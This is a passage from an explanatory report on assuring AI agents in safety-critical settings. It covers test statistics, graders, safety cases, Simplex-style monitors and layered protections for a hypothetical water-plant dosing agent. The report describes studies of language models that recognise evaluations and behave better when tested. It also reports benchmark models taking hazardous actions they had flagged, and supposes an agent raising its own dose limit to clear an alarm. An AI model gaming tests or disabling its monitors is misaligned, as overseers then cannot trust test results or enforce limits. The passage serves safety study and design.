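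For known hazardous scenarios (area 2), engineers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, test them, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They cannot do this directly for unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), so they try to discover them, for example through long drives on public roads and simulations with randomly varied conditions.

Developers also need to know when to stop testing. An acceptance criterion sets the highest tolerable risk, and a validation target sets how much testing is needed to show that the function meets it. In an invented example, suppose the criterion allows one injury from false braking per 10⁸ hours of driving, and one false braking in 100 leads to an injury. False braking may then occur at most once per 10⁶ hours. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula gives a validation target of three million hours without a false braking, which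 would take 100 cars driving day and night almost three and a half years.

The argument about the remaining unknown scenarios rests on evidence that the search was systematic, that the test drives met the validation target, and that new triggering conditions have become rare. Engineers can quantify this last point with the Good-Turing estimate. If they have logged 10,000 triggering events and 200 of them belong to types that appeared only once, about 2% of future events will be of types not yet in the log. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

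Unknown scenarios can also be common as a group even if each one is very rare. If a thousand types each occur once in a million hours, a car meets one of them every thousand hours on average, and fixing one type removes only a thousandth of the problem. ISO 21448 therefore includes monitoring after release, so manufacturers can respond to scenarios they missed.

### Data and operating conditions in ISO/PAS 8800

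ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires. It treats a dataset much as other standards treat software. Developers set requirements for the data, design the collection, check the result and maintain it. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement might be that the data include enough people in wheelchairs and enough night-time images.

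*ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a functional safety engineer's blog post in Embedded Computing Design, lists new evidence including the origin of the training data and proof that the model works on data outside the training set. Developers must also define the conditions in which the AI is expected to operate safely, including weather and sensor limits, and show that the car enforces those limits while driving.

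Detecting when a system has left the conditions it was validated for is easier for a car than for an agent. A car can measure rain, darkness and speed and hand back control when one exceeds its limit. An agent running a water plant could do the same with temperature and flow, but no instrument measures whether a maintenance note is unlike the notes in the validation tests.

### Tests that represent use

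Drives on public roads, random simulations and tests of an agent all support a claim about future use through the same argument. It has four premises:

- The tests follow the operational profile.
- The tests are independent of each other.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The software behaves in the tests as it will behave in use.

Testers can check part of the premise about the operational profile with a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the generated test cases with the distribution they should follow. Strigini and Littlewood warn that this checks only the generator. It cannot show that the software will encounter the intended distribution in use.

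Random sampling can also miss a rare weakness. In an example from Strigini and Littlewood, one input in 100 is peculiar and the software fails on a tenth of those, so it fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. If a tester runs 1,000 cases in the same proportions, ten will be peculiar, and there is a 35% chance that none of them fails. A tester who suspects the peculiar inputs could run 100 of them, expect about ten failures, and then reduce their weight when calculating the overall rate. A wrong guess about where the software is weak can make the estimate worse, and Strigini and Littlewood think it may be best not to adjust the mix of inputs when testers expect very reliable software to pass without failure.

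Software failures often come in bursts, for example because the first one corrupted stored data. If testers count successive runs as independent when they are not, their estimate of the failure rate tends to be too optimistic. Strigini and Littlewood suggest counting longer units that are independent of one another, such as whole space missions. For an agent, the natural unit is a complete task, since each command depends on the text of the earlier ones. If an agent sends 10,000 commands over 200 tasks and all are safe, the test supports a failure rate below 1.5% per task, but not one below 0.03% per command.

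### Graders that miss failures

At 300,000 tests, nobody can read every answer, so developers often use a second language model as a grader. Strigini and Littlewood call the share of failures that a grader notices its coverage. If the coverage is d and the software fails with probability p, a test produces a noticed failure with probability dp. The chance of noticing no failures in n tests is therefore (1 − dp)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, as in the zero-failure formula, gives the upper bound

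p ≤ ln(1/α) / (d × n).

If the grader notices a fraction d of misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1/d times as high as with a perfect grader. With d = 0.9, it is 11% higher. To reach the same bound, the guardrail at the water plant would need about 333,000 tests without a noticed miss instead of 300,000, which adds less than ten hours at one test a second.

The main danger is that d, the fraction of failures the grader detects, may change. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and the grader detects 90 of the failures. The developers fix the causes of those 90. The new version still fails in 10 of 10,000 tasks, but the grader can't detect any of these failures, so d is now zero. The grader reports no failures in another 10,000 tests, and a developer who still assumes d = 0.9 calculates an upper bound of one failure in 3,000 tasks. The true rate is one in 1,000, and more testing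 would push the calculated bound further below it. Strigini and Littlewood allow for coverage that varies with the failure rate, but this requires knowing how it varies.

To measure d, the share of failures that the grader catches, testers can give it known failures. If it catches 29 out of 29, they can claim with 95% confidence that d is above 0.9. That figure applies to failures like those 29, and failures already found are likely to be the more obvious ones. A grader built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's mistakes and accept a wrong dose for the same reason that the agent chose it.

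Grading the physical result is better where possible. A simulator of the water plant can calculate the chemical concentration after each command, and a fixed rule can compare it with the limit. The grade then depends on the simulator rather than on whether the agent's explanation sounds right.

### Models that recognise a test

The assumption that software behaves in tests as it does in use has caused some problems even with conventional programs. Testers often add code that monitors internal values and remove it before release. Strigini and Littlewood note that the released program then differs from the one that passed the tests, and recommend running both versions side by side to look for discrepancies.

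A language model can behave differently in a test than in real use, even when the program is unchanged, because its input may contain signs that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. One question was whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

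The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families had the highest in its family. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

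Some of the signs are obvious. One task in the collection calls for a business spreadsheet and includes a sentence saying that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this sentence as decisive, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical work on the grounds that real work includes reviews too.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly. Models sometimes mention being tested without being asked. According to company reports that Li and colleagues cite, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

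A model that never mentions a test may still represent one internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activations of six models with publicly available weights. A simple linear measure separated evaluation prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet when the models answered each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would mention a test, so searching a model's written reasoning for suspicion is a poor way to check whether it has recognised one.

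Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's own values bias its answers, provides the clearest evidence on this. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell for almost all the models they tried, in many cases greatly. Models can therefore behave better when told about a test, but the study does not show how often they detect a test by themselves and then adjust. Without the added sentence, most models in the study gave little or no sign of suspicion.

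The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves safely in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. In the remaining tests it behaves normally. Only a share 1 − r of the tests then provides any evidence, and the bound becomes

p ≤ ln(1/α) / (d × (1 − r) × n).

With d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, a run of 3,000 tests without a noticed failure supports a failure rate of about one in 180, instead of one in 1,000. Nobody has measured r for any current model. An AUROC cannot replace it, because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts when asked, while r describes what the model does unprompted. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

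Making tests more realistic has so far only slightly reduced models' ability to recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewriting the system prompts of test cases for 35 open models lowered this ability by at most about 0.10 AUROC in any model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

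### A benchmark score for agent safety

A public benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in laboratories and kitchens. Each task combines a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the operator asks the model to put everything that has to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for reagents. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times.

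Alt presented each task in six settings that contained the same information, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The models took the hazardous action in 14% of the chat episodes and 47% of the simulated-arm episodes. The rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three commercial models showed no measurable increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance of the hazard does not explain most of the unsafe actions.

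The benchmark does not meet the premise about the operational profile. Alt put the hazard in each hazardous task by hand, so a laboratory cannot use the score to estimate how often its own robot will do something dangerous. The difference between chat and robot control also shows how misleading a profile can be when it has the right situations but the wrong interface.

The 11,480 episodes are also not independent. The ten runs of a task in the same setting differ only in the model's random sampling, so Alt treats the task as the statistical unit. Even if the eleven tasks were a random sample of a laboratory's hazards, safe handling of all eleven would show only, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 24% of such hazards.

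The benchmark comes closest to meeting the premise about recognising failures. With the simulated arm, fixed rules check whether the scene ever entered an unsafe state. In the settings where the model gives a single answer, a language model grades it. Alt graded 50 of those answers without seeing the grader's verdict and agreed on 48. The other two were false alarms by the grader. Alt also judged safe all 33 answers to hazardous tasks and their safer variants that the grader had passed. With only 33 checked, up to 9% of the answers that the grader passes could be unsafe. That is accurate enough to compare rates of 14% and 47%, but far too uncertain to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

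It is unknown whether the models would behave the same way in a real laboratory. In early versions of the benchmark, they often identified the scenario as a possible test when a hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. This should make such identification less likely, but the model still receives computer-generated images and controls a simulated arm.

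A poor score is more useful to an assessor than a good one. If a model puts the culture into the fridge, someone has to explain why it would not do so in a real laboratory, even though the test tasks are few and unrepresentative. A perfect score would support an estimate of the failure rate only if all four premises held.

### Safety cases

No single test result can establish that a system is safe, so many engineers favour a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, the developer builds a safety case by stating claims, giving an argument for each and attaching the evidence. The standard contains long lists of topics and known pitfalls that the argument has to address, but it does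 not prescribe design techniques or a number of test miles. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show whether the claims still hold once the product is in use.

In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) argue that such a case fills a gap in standards like IEC 61508. Following a prescribed process makes the results of tests and reviews more trustworthy, but someone still has to make the argument that connects those results to the particular safety function. They cite a review by McDermid, who found no evidence that the processes for higher integrity levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

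Jackson wants a case that lists every assumption it has not justified and that an outsider can check with much less effort than it took to build. A case for the guardrail at the water plant would have to list, for example, the assumptions that the generated commands resemble the agent's real mistakes and that the grader's coverage still holds after the latest corrections. The plant might have little evidence for either assumption, but an assessor could see that and reduce the credit.

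The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe, as engineers do in a hazard analysis.

An accident in 2006 supports her view. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, prepared over the preceding years, had missed the danger. In a review published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. He also criticised the independent adviser, who had approved the work without checking it properly.

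Benchmark scores can easily be biased in the same way, because a developer can choose among many benchmarks, graders and prompts and report the combination with the best result. Setting all of these and the pass mark before the test removes much of that freedom. An assessor can also ask for the unreported runs and pay a separate team to look for failures. That team should be free to change the tasks, because the developer may already have corrected every failure that the published tasks reveal.

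## Fail-safe design around an untrusted component

Fail-safe design limits the harm a failure can cause, whereas compliant development, past operation and validation are used to argue that complex software rarely fails. The argument is that the complex component does not need certification to the same level if a simple, fully analysed element can detect danger and force a safe state in time. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot occur, such as a dosing pump with its power cut.

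The argument has five premises:

- A safe state exists, and the equipment can still reach it when the danger appears.
- The danger shows up in signals that the monitor can trust.
- The monitor detects the danger and completes its response before harm occurs.
- The complex component cannot disable the monitor or starve it of processor time or data.
- The monitor itself has the systematic capability that the safety function requires.

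Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this design with two hypothetical sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, but sorting takes longer when the fast program fails.

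Sorting is an easy case because a wrong answer does no harm before it is checked. A controller's commands act on the world, and often nobody can tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha proposes checking whether the equipment could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has a high-performing but unverified controller, a simpler trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. A state is *admissible* if the system is within every safety limit at that moment. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls an admissible state *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on.

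Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer stop in time. A car at distance d from the wall that can brake at a rate a is recoverable only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad.

Suppose the car is 50 metres away, drives at 28 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 28² / (2 × 8) = 49 metres to stop. The decision module repeats the following steps every tenth of a second:

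1. The advanced controller proposes a command, in this case to hold the speed.
2. The decision module predicts the state one period later. The car would be 47.2 metres from the wall and still need 49 metres to stop.
3. Since that state is not recoverable, the module rejects the command and the trusted controller brakes. The car stops a metre from the wall.
4. When the car is safely back inside the recoverable region, the module may return control to the advanced controller.

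If control returns to the untrusted controller too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out the equipment. The rule for switching back in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore includes a minimum time under the trusted controller, so that the system has stabilised first.

Few systems have a recoverable region as simple as the car's. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the way engineers characterise this region limits the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues explain that regions calculated in advance may be much smaller than the true ones, in which case the trusted controller intervenes too early. The alternative is to simulate the recovery manoeuvre while the system runs, which is usually easier, but the forecast becomes less accurate as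 the manoeuvre gets longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the backup controller. The code that does the checking must then be proven correct instead. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

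Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

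ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this idea into a certification practice, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The untrusted component, called the "complex function", may be any component developed outside accepted aviation practice, including machine learning. Four kinds of trusted component surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function's output reaches the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions take over when necessary.

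ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The distance between them must allow for how far the aircraft could travel during the whole response. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, and the system needs 0.5 seconds to detect a problem, 0.1 to switch and 4 to turn the drone around. The drone could travel 92 metres in that time, so the threshold must be at least 92 metres inside the bounds, plus a margin for position errors.

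The designer also has to calculate the system's coverage, which consists of the operating conditions where both a monitor and a recovery function work:

coverage = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some recovery function covers).

Outside this set the architecture guarantees nothing, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the system there.

Certification depends entirely on the trusted components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues state in *ASTM F3269*, their paper on the drafting of the standard, that these components need the same assurance level as the function they constrain. If a failure of the autopilot could be catastrophic, its monitor must meet the strictest level. The manufacturer should then be able to update the autopilot with little change to the certification. ASTM warns designers against using the architecture to make up for a poor complex function.

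ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers two related patterns: a detection mechanism that triggers a switch, and a supervision function that uses constraints to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. At the water plant, a switch would remove the agent's control of the pump, while a constraint could reduce an excessive dose to the permitted maximum and leave the agent in control. A second language model would make a poor supervisor in either pattern, because nobody can fully analyse it.

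### A system that pulls fighter jets out of dives

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 has used this architecture since 2014. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented. The system continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. When that path is about to come within an error buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

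In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. During the instructor's third radio call to recover, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acted and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

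Lockheed Martin helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Treating the remaining 2% as the share of demands on which the system fails gives a PFD of 0.02, in the SIL 1 band. The count of saves cannot confirm this figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the record is good evidence that a monitor can rescue a component whose behaviour nobody can specify, here the pilot, when the map is accurate and the physics is well understood.

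### Non-interference on one computer

A monitor cannot protect against a component that can stop it. When safety and non-safety functions share a computer, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 requires developers to treat all of the software as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures of the non-safety functions cannot affect the safety functions. When functions with different SILs share a computer, the highest SIL applies to all of the software unless the developers show that the functions are independent or that the design controls any violation of independence.

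Spatial independence means that one program cannot change another's data. Developers can achieve it with hardware that confines each program to its own area of memory. Temporal independence means that one program cannot make another miss its deadline by occupying the processor or holding a shared resource. A fixed schedule can guarantee the monitor a slice of time in every cycle, and a timer can terminate any program that overruns. IEC provides guidance on both kinds of independence, and on the supporting software, in an annex to the software part.

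The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can also crash the trusted controller or the decision module. Sha describes a project to put the trusted controller directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults cannot reach it. Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires complete separation between a plant's safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

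If the water plant ran the agent and the dose limit on one computer without proof that they were independent, the language model would also have to meet the SIL 3 requirements, and no supplier could show that it did. Memory protection alone would not be enough, because an agent can interfere with the limit through its ordinary permissions. If one of its tools can edit configuration files, it might raise the dose limit to clear an alarm it has classified as faulty. The simplest remedy is to put the limit on a separate controller, where staff can change it only with a physical key.

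### Two protections for the dosing pump

Suppose the water plant treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour and normally adds 100 grams of chlorine to it, or 1 milligram per litre. Suppose also that more than 5 milligrams per litre is dangerous. Treated water takes 20 minutes to travel from the pump to the valve at the plant's outlet. The plant installs two protections, both separate from the agent's computer.

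| | Coded dose limit | Hardwired concentration trip |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Requested dose and measured water flow | Chlorine concentration from a separate analyser |
| Condition | Dose would exceed 3 milligrams per litre | Concentration exceeds 4 milligrams per litre |
| Time needed | A tenth of a second | 6 minutes |
| Time available | Until the pump changes speed | 20 minutes |
| State it forces | Pump runs no faster than the current flow allows | Pump loses power and the outlet valve closes |

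The limiter has to recalculate the maximum dose continuously, even when the agent sends nothing. If the flow drops from 100 to 20 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 100 grams an hour that was harmless at the higher flow gives 5 milligrams per litre. If the limiter only rejected new commands, the pump would keep dosing at the old rate. If the flow meter fails, the limiter has to stop the pump.

The trip takes six minutes: two for the water to reach the analyser, three for the analyser to respond, and one for the valve to close. Closing the outlet valve keeps the overdosed water inside the plant, with 14 minutes to spare. Cutting the pump's power would not be enough, because by then the pipe already holds several minutes' worth of overdosed water.

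The dose limit and the analyser trip protect against different problems. If a supplier delivers chlorine at four times the usual strength, the pump rate stays normal and the dose limit does not act, but the analyser measures the excess chlorine. If the analyser's sensor is dirty and reads low, only the dose limit still works. Engineers may multiply the two failure probabilities only if the protections fail independently. If the analyser contains software, it needs the same systematic capability as the rest of the trip.

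Unlike a guardrail that misses a certain share of unsafe commands, a fixed trip fails by breaking, like the sticking valve. The accident frequency therefore cannot rise much above the rate at which the trip breaks, even if every command from the agent is unsafe, so the plant no longer needs an estimate of the agent's error rate. This holds only if the trip has no systematic gap, such as a type of overdose that its analyser cannot measure.

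### Diagnostic functions

The example requires a dangerous failure rate of no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A single trip might fail dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 100 times too often. Diagnostic functions, which look for faults in the safety system and trigger a defined response, can close much of this gap. If they catch 99% of the dangerous faults in time and force the safe state, the remaining rate is

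10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The third edition of IEC 61508-2 introduces requirements on diagnostic functions in clause 7.4.12, according to IEC's summary of changes. The 2010 edition already restricts the credit for diagnostics when a high-demand function has no redundant hardware. Either testing and responding must together take less time than the hazard takes to develop, or the tests must run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. With ten demands a year, a test every eight hours would satisfy the second condition. If all 10,000 commands were unsafe, the trip would need a test about every 30 seconds. Electronics can test themselves that often, but the plant cannot fully close its outlet valve every 30 seconds to test it.

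Engineers also have to measure what share of faults the diagnostics catch. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) examines a computer that should switch to a second processor when the first fails. No such design can detect the failure and switch every time. To meet the paper's target of two failures in a million ten-hour missions, the switch has to succeed in more than 99.95% of cases. Demonstrating this requires injecting about 20,000 faults, which takes two weeks at one a minute. For stricter targets, the paper recommends a design whose fault handling engineers can prove correct, because testing by fault injection would take years.

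### Where the premises come under strain

An aircraft in flight has no safe resting state like that of a pump with its power off. Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe periodic movements instead, such as circling for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, so the trusted controller eventually has to land the aircraft or hand it to someone who can. The more the trusted controller has to do, the harder it is to analyse fully. The German Aerospace Center's cargo drone project chose a simpler response. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight before the drone reaches a populated area, even though the drone may be lost.

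If the agent emails a hospital that the water is safe to drink, retracting the email cannot restore a safe state once someone has acted on it. Any check must therefore happen before sending. The plant can make time for one by holding every message for ten minutes, but the delay does not provide a trustworthy signal of whether the message is safe to send. A fixed rule can compare the recipient with an approved list, but it can check whether the statement is true only if the message is reduced to fields that the rule can compare with measurements.

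Deleting a database is different because a copy can make it reversible. The recoverable region consists of the states in which an intact, recent copy exists somewhere the agent cannot change it. With hourly copies, the plant loses at most an hour of records, but it must also manage without the database until staff restore it. If the agent can delete the copies too, it may delete the last one while the database is still intact. This breaks no limit at that moment, but it removes the means of recovery. It therefore violates what Hobbs and colleagues call viability, the requirement that an action leave a safe action available later.

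Commands that are each safe alone can also be dangerous together. Suppose 300 grams of chlorine bring a 60-cubic-metre tank to the danger level. A rule that allows up to 100 grams per command would accept four 100-gram commands in a row, for a total of 400 grams. The monitor needs to keep a running total or measure the chlorine in the water. Chlorine is easy to monitor because a single quantity captures the effect of all earlier commands.

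Many sequences have no such quantity. An agent may open a drain valve for maintenance, silence an alarm for the same job and later start a pump. Each command has a legitimate use, but together they could flood a room without warning. An interlock, which prevents two conditions from holding at once, can rule out a combination that somebody has thought of, but 100 possible commands form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, even ignoring order. Engineers can avoid listing them all if they can measure the harm directly, for example with a water sensor on the floor that cuts the pump's power.

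### False trips and the danger of stopping

PFD and PFH do not count false trips, in which a protection acts unnecessarily, but false trips can still undermine safety. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of the agent's safe commands, it produces about 100 false alarms a year, alongside at most ten real ones. Operators who see that nine alarms in ten are false may start to override all of them.

Because of this risk, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, the developers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then classed an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Acting later reduces false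 alarms but leaves less room for errors in the map or the forecast.

The acceptable rate of false trips depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where missing a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily. The water plant can reduce false trips by installing three analysers and closing the outlet only when at least two read high. If each analyser independently gives a false high reading for one hour once a year, two false readings will overlap about once in 1,500 years. However, if two analysers read low at the same time, the system can miss an overdose.

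Critics of fail-safe design reply that stopping can itself be dangerous. The interlock on the Airbus at Warsaw, which disabled reverse thrust to prevent one kind of accident, contributed to a different kind. Suppose one in 10,000 shutdowns at the water plant leads to serious harm, for example because firefighters run out of water. With 100 false shutdowns a year, such harm would occur once a century on average, which is 100 times the tolerable rate of overdoses. The protection could therefore meet its own target for preventing overdoses and still make the plant more dangerous.

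This is a reason to include the safe state in the hazard analysis and to match the response to the danger. ASTM allows several recovery functions and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. The coded dose limit can act often because it only slows the pump, but the concentration trip should act rarely because it cuts off the supply. If the town's storage tank holds eight hours of water, closing the outlet is safe only if staff restore the supply within that time.

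## When the credit for separate protections can be multiplied

The dose limit and the concentration trip at the water plant protect against the same accident. Plants often have several such protections, which engineers call layers. If the layers fail independently, the frequency of the accident is the frequency of the event that starts it multiplied by the PFD of each layer. Suppose a conventional dosing controller fails dangerously once in ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the overdose one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The overdose frequency is then

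0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per year,

or once in 10,000 years, which just meets the plant's target.

The result is wrong if the alarm and the trip read the same analyser, because both are then exposed to a common-cause failure, a single fault or event that disables several protections at once. Suppose the analyser fails on one demand in 200, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. The alarm also stays silent on those demands, so the two layers fail together with a probability of about 0.0055 instead of 0.001. The overdose is now expected once in about 1,800 years, although each layer's PFD is unchanged.

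### Tests for an independent layer

In process plants that follow IEC 61511, engineers usually apply four tests before they give a layer separate credit:

- Specificity: the layer can prevent the accident in question by itself.
- Independence: it works whatever started the event and whether or not the other layers have failed.
- Dependability: it reduces the risk at least tenfold, and engineers can support the figure.
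- Auditability: staff can test and inspect it regularly.

The alarm on the shared analyser fails the second test. Such links are easy to overlook. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that a shared means of communication can compromise independence, and so can using the same model of smart sensor in both the control system and the protection system. Two such sensors run the same software even if they are in different rooms and have separate power supplies. The third edition of IEC 61508-2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures in Annex E.

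### Limits on credit for ordinary control systems

An ordinary control system can also act as a protection, for example by closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. IEC 61511 allows a company to claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for this, unless it builds and manages the control system to the standard. The company may also count no more than two such layers for one accident, or one if a fault in the control system started the event. Without this second limit, a company could multiply four unassessed tenfold reductions and claim a PFD of 10⁻⁴.

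A second limit restricts how rarely the control system can be assumed to cause demands. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1 does not allow a claimed dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that is not itself a safety system. That is about 0.088 failures per year, or one in 11 years. Both limits are at the least strict end of SIL 1, so a company that wants to claim anything better has to supply the evidence that a SIL requires.

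The second limit matters for the dosing agent. Suppose its supplier reports that a new version sends a dangerous command only once a century. The plant still has to assume one every 11 years. To meet the target of one overdose in 10,000 years with a single protection, that protection needs a PFD of

10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.088 ≈ 0.0011,

which is in the SIL 2 band. A better agent cannot reduce the requirement any further.

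### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two copies of a program share every fault, so in N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Early supporters assumed that teams who worked apart would produce programs that failed independently. The combined system could then be reliable even if each version was fairly unreliable, and someone proposed buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

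In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

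Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher cannot explain the shared failures.

Some of the faults were mistakes that many competent people might make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

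Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The count also treats an error in any of 241 results per test as a failure. Nearly all of these results were intermediate, so a coincident failure did not always mean two wrong launch decisions. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it does not give engineers a correction factor for other software.

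### How varying difficulty produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model in which separately built programs fail together even though their developers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

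mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product of the average failure probabilities, and the variance is the error from using that product alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and it can never be negative, so in this model the average pair is never more reliable than it would be if the failures were independent.

The error can be large. Suppose two guardrails check the agent's commands at the water plant. Each misses 99% of the types of unsafe command with probability 10⁻⁴, and the remaining 1%, perhaps commands that depend on a misleading maintenance note, with probability 0.5. (The percentages refer to how often the commands occur.) The average miss rate of each guardrail is

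0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051.

An engineer who multiplies the two averages gets 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true joint miss rate is

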